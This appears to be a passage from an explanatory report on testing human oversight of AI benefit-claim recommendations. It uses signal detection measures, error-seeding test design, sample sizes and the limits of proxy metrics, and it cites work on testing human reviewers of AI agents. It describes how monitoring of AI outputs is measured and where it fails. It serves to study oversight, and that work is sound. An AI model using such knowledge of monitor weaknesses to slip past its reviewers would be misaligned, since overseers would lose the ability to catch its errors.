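|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
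| Right recommendations rejected | 2 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Overreliance | 95% | 70% |
| Under-reliance | 1.1% | 10% |
| Correct decisions | 179 of 200 (89.5%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |

With B, officers catch five more errors but reject 16 more correct recommendations, so they make 11 more wrong decisions overall. A manager who looked only at overreliance would still choose B, because officers catch six times as many errors with it. Someone relying on published research could easily make the same mistake. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured under-reliance, although some used other measures that cover both kinds of error.

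B might still be the better choice. A missed error leaves an eligible person without housing support, while a wrongful rejection means paying someone who isn't entitled to it. B does less harm than A only if a missed error does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection (16 ÷ 5). An office could reasonably decide that losing a home is that much worse than an overpayment it may be able to recover.

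The break-even figure depends on how often the software is wrong. If it were wrong on 5% of claims instead of 10%, and officers rejected the same shares of right and wrong recommendations, officers using B would catch 2.5 more errors per 200 claims and wrongly reject about 17 more recommendations. To break even, a missed error would then have to cost about 6.8 times as much as a wrongly rejected recommendation.

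Officers would have made 180 correct decisions by accepting everything, more than they made with either interface. Interface A improves on that only if a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The office should therefore include the software's own results in the comparison, or it may choose between two screens that both make decisions worse.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

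Officers might catch more errors either because they have become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones or because they now reject more recommendations overall. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

In the benefits test, the "signal" is a wrong recommendation. The hit rate (H) is the share of wrong recommendations that officers reject, and the false alarm rate (F) is the share of right ones that they reject. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

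sensitivity: d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. If officers reject right and wrong recommendations equally often, d' is 0. A higher c means officers demand more evidence before rejecting a recommendation.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Z(H) | −1.64 | −0.52 |
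| Z(F) | −2.29 | −1.28 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Threshold (c) | 1.97 | 0.90 |

With B, the threshold falls by more than half and sensitivity hardly rises, so officers have mostly become more suspicious. If they had kept the sensitivity they had with A and lowered their threshold until they caught six errors, they would have rejected about 22 correct recommendations. With B they rejected 18, so their slightly better sensitivity prevented only about four wrong rejections.

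A more useful interface would help officers catch six errors while still rejecting only two correct recommendations. Sensitivity would then be 1.76, and 92% of decisions would be correct. A message like B's might not achieve this because it mainly addresses motivation. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), people can also miss signs of a problem because of a poor interface, too little time, or a lack of attention or training.

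A feature can also make people less suspicious. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw the system's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone.

The extra detail made people accept more advice, both right and wrong. They followed right advice more often (74.7% compared with 69.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% compared with 41.9%). On these figures, their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d') stayed at about 0.3. The effect came from cars on which the two assessments agreed, where rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right.

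Average accuracy still rose by 2.2 percentage points, although that could be due to chance. Such a rise is possible because, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) explains, users who are less accurate than an AI system make better decisions by accepting more of its advice, even if they can't tell which advice is good. When users are more accurate than the system, accepting more of its advice can make their decisions worse.

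Comparing accuracy alone can also miss a change in threshold. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a theme connected some of the words in a set of 16. People who received AI recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people who had no AI, but accuracy and d' did not differ significantly. Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias", but it isn't necessarily harmful. The baseline threshold in their model was strict (1.16), so the recommendations moved people towards the neutral value of zero.

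### How much 20 errors can show

The catch rates for A and B each come from only 20 wrong recommendations. B's rate was 30% (95% confidence interval about 15% to 52%), and A's was 5% (about 1% to 24%). If the interfaces were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time.

The rejection rates for right recommendations are more certain because the test has 180 such recommendations. Officers reject 10% of them with B (interval 6% to 15%) and 1% with A (0.3% to 4%), so the test gives stronger evidence of B's drawback than of its benefit.

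The difference in sensitivity (d') is about 0.12, with a rough 95% interval from −1.1 to 1.4, so B could have made officers much better or much worse at spotting errors.

If the true catch rates were 5% and 30%, the office would need about 35 seeded errors per interface for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a rise from 5% to 15%, it would need about 140 per interface. These numbers are optimistic because they are calculated as if every decision were independent, but one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other and some errors are easier to spot than others.

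Mishra's experiment shows how much the choice of errors matters. People rejected wrong advice more often when the two assessments disagreed (46.5%) than when they agreed (31.2%). The study had 240 participants, but each figure is based on only eight cars. When the researchers compared cars instead of individual judgements, the difference could have been due to chance. The benefits office should therefore seed many different mistakes. If all 20 involve back payments, the test shows only whether officers catch that kind of mistake.

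### Making seeded errors realistic

An officer would notice a monthly income of £2 million at once with any interface, so the office should instead test with mistakes copied from appeals, complaints and earlier audits. These sources contain only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the test may still be too easy. Some seeded errors should be omissions, such as a missing warning about a fraudulent claim, since features that reduce commission errors may not help officers notice these. The file must also contain enough evidence for a careful officer to find each mistake.

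The frequency of errors in a test matters as much as their kind, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research consistently attributes this mainly to a change in people's threshold for reporting a target, not in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. A test full of errors would therefore measure officers when they are more suspicious than on a normal day.

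Tests take a long time if errors are as rare as they are in real use. If the software is wrong on one claim in 200, a test needs 4,000 claims to include 20 errors. One officer deciding 40 claims a day would take 100 working days to get through them, but 20 officers could do it in five.

The office also has to decide whether to tell officers about the errors they miss. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short run of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets afterwards, even when targets became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this was the only one of seven methods one team tried that helped people find more rare targets. It also produced more false alarms, as B does. Feedback can therefore be useful training, but giving it during a test will change the behaviour the office is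 trying to measure.

Evidence on whether regular seeding keeps officers alert is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images with known targets did not improve sensitivity over having each image screened twice.

### Seeding errors in live work

Some industries already test staff during ordinary work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two American examples. Airport screeners see fictitious weapons on their X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. The researchers want similar tests of the people who review AI agents' work at leading AI companies. They say nobody has yet run such a test or published the results.

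The airport programme shows that collecting the results can be harder than planting the errors. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that airports had submitted incomplete results in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because the software could not upload them automatically. In a separate programme, people tested screeners by trying to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. The screening agency concluded in 2015 that the recorded pass rates probably overstated screeners' performance.

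The agency later concluded that the fictitious weapons kept screeners vigilant but were little help in designing training, because they appeared at random. The programme did not involve AI advice, and its data are more than ten years old, so it is better evidence about how to run such a programme than about how many errors officers would catch.

Seeding errors is unsafe if a missed error could harm someone before anyone corrects it. If the test team plants a false refusal in a real claim and the officer approves it, the claimant could lose their home. The team should use altered copies of closed claims and make sure the system cannot send letters or change payments for them. If a decision takes effect immediately, as when a nurse gives a drug, the team should run the test in a simulator.

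Tests can also be unfair to staff. An officer who misses two out of three seeded errors in a month may just have been unlucky, so the office should use the results to judge the interface, not to rank individuals. It should tell officers that it runs tests, but not which claims are involved, and lower their daily target to allow for the extra work. If managers punish missed errors but ignore wrongful rejections, officers have good reason to reject anything doubtful.

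When seeding errors is too risky, a benefits office can look for errors in past decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether a person reviewed each AI output, how much AI helped with the review, what defects turned up later, how serious they were and how long they took to discover. The office could have experienced officers re-decide a random sample of old claims without seeing the recommendation. This adds no risk to claimants, but if the software is wrong on 5% of claims, the office would have to recheck about 400 to find 20 errors. It would also miss any error that doesn't show in the file.

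### What other measures miss

Offices often rely on measures that are easier to collect than the number of seeded errors caught.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Felt accountability | Whether users noticed the feature and expect to answer to someone | Whether they check anything |
| Intention | What users think they would do | What they do on a busy day |
| Time | How long a case stayed open | Whether users were examining the evidence |
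| Sources opened | Whether users could have seen the evidence | Whether they read, understood and believed it |
| Override rate | How often users reject advice | Whether they rejected the wrong advice |
| Weight given to advice | How far users moved towards the advice | Whether they should have moved |
| Final accuracy | How many decisions were right | Whether users caught errors or just followed good software |

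People often take a high approval rate as a sign of carelessness. Officers approve 98.5% of the recommendations with A and 88% with B, and a perfect officer would approve 90%. Only six of the 24 rejections with B are right, but a manager who knew the software's error rate might think from the approval rate that B's officers were nearly perfect.

Override rates also miss people who use part of the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They sometimes picked a treatment one step away from a plan the AI had mentioned, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions when the advice was poor. A simple count would record those choices as rejections, even though the AI had influenced them.

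Weight on advice measures partial influence, but only if the user gives a first answer that differs from the advice. When the two match, the formula divides by zero, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or reached the same answer independently. An office that drops these cases from its calculation will overlook claims on which the officer and the software made the same mistake.

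Longer viewing can reflect closer scrutiny, confusion or a break from the task. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation. The slower group's sensitivity was not significantly higher.

A new screen may get attention just because it is new, and officers may work more carefully because they know someone is studying them. As in the antibiotic trial, the office needs a control group to avoid crediting the feature with improvements that would have happened anyway. Ideally, the control group's screen should also change in a noticeable but irrelevant way.

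Observation can affect the results even when a test has a control group. Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with seeded flaws probably overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. If everyone is already checking more carefully than usual, the test may also understate how much a feature would help in ordinary use.

Hypothetical stories don't test whether people can find an error, which is the hardest part of the job. A story for benefits officers like those in Vance's survey would have to mention the back payment, and most officers would probably say they would correct it. At work, they have to find out for themselves which of the 40 claims contains the mistake.
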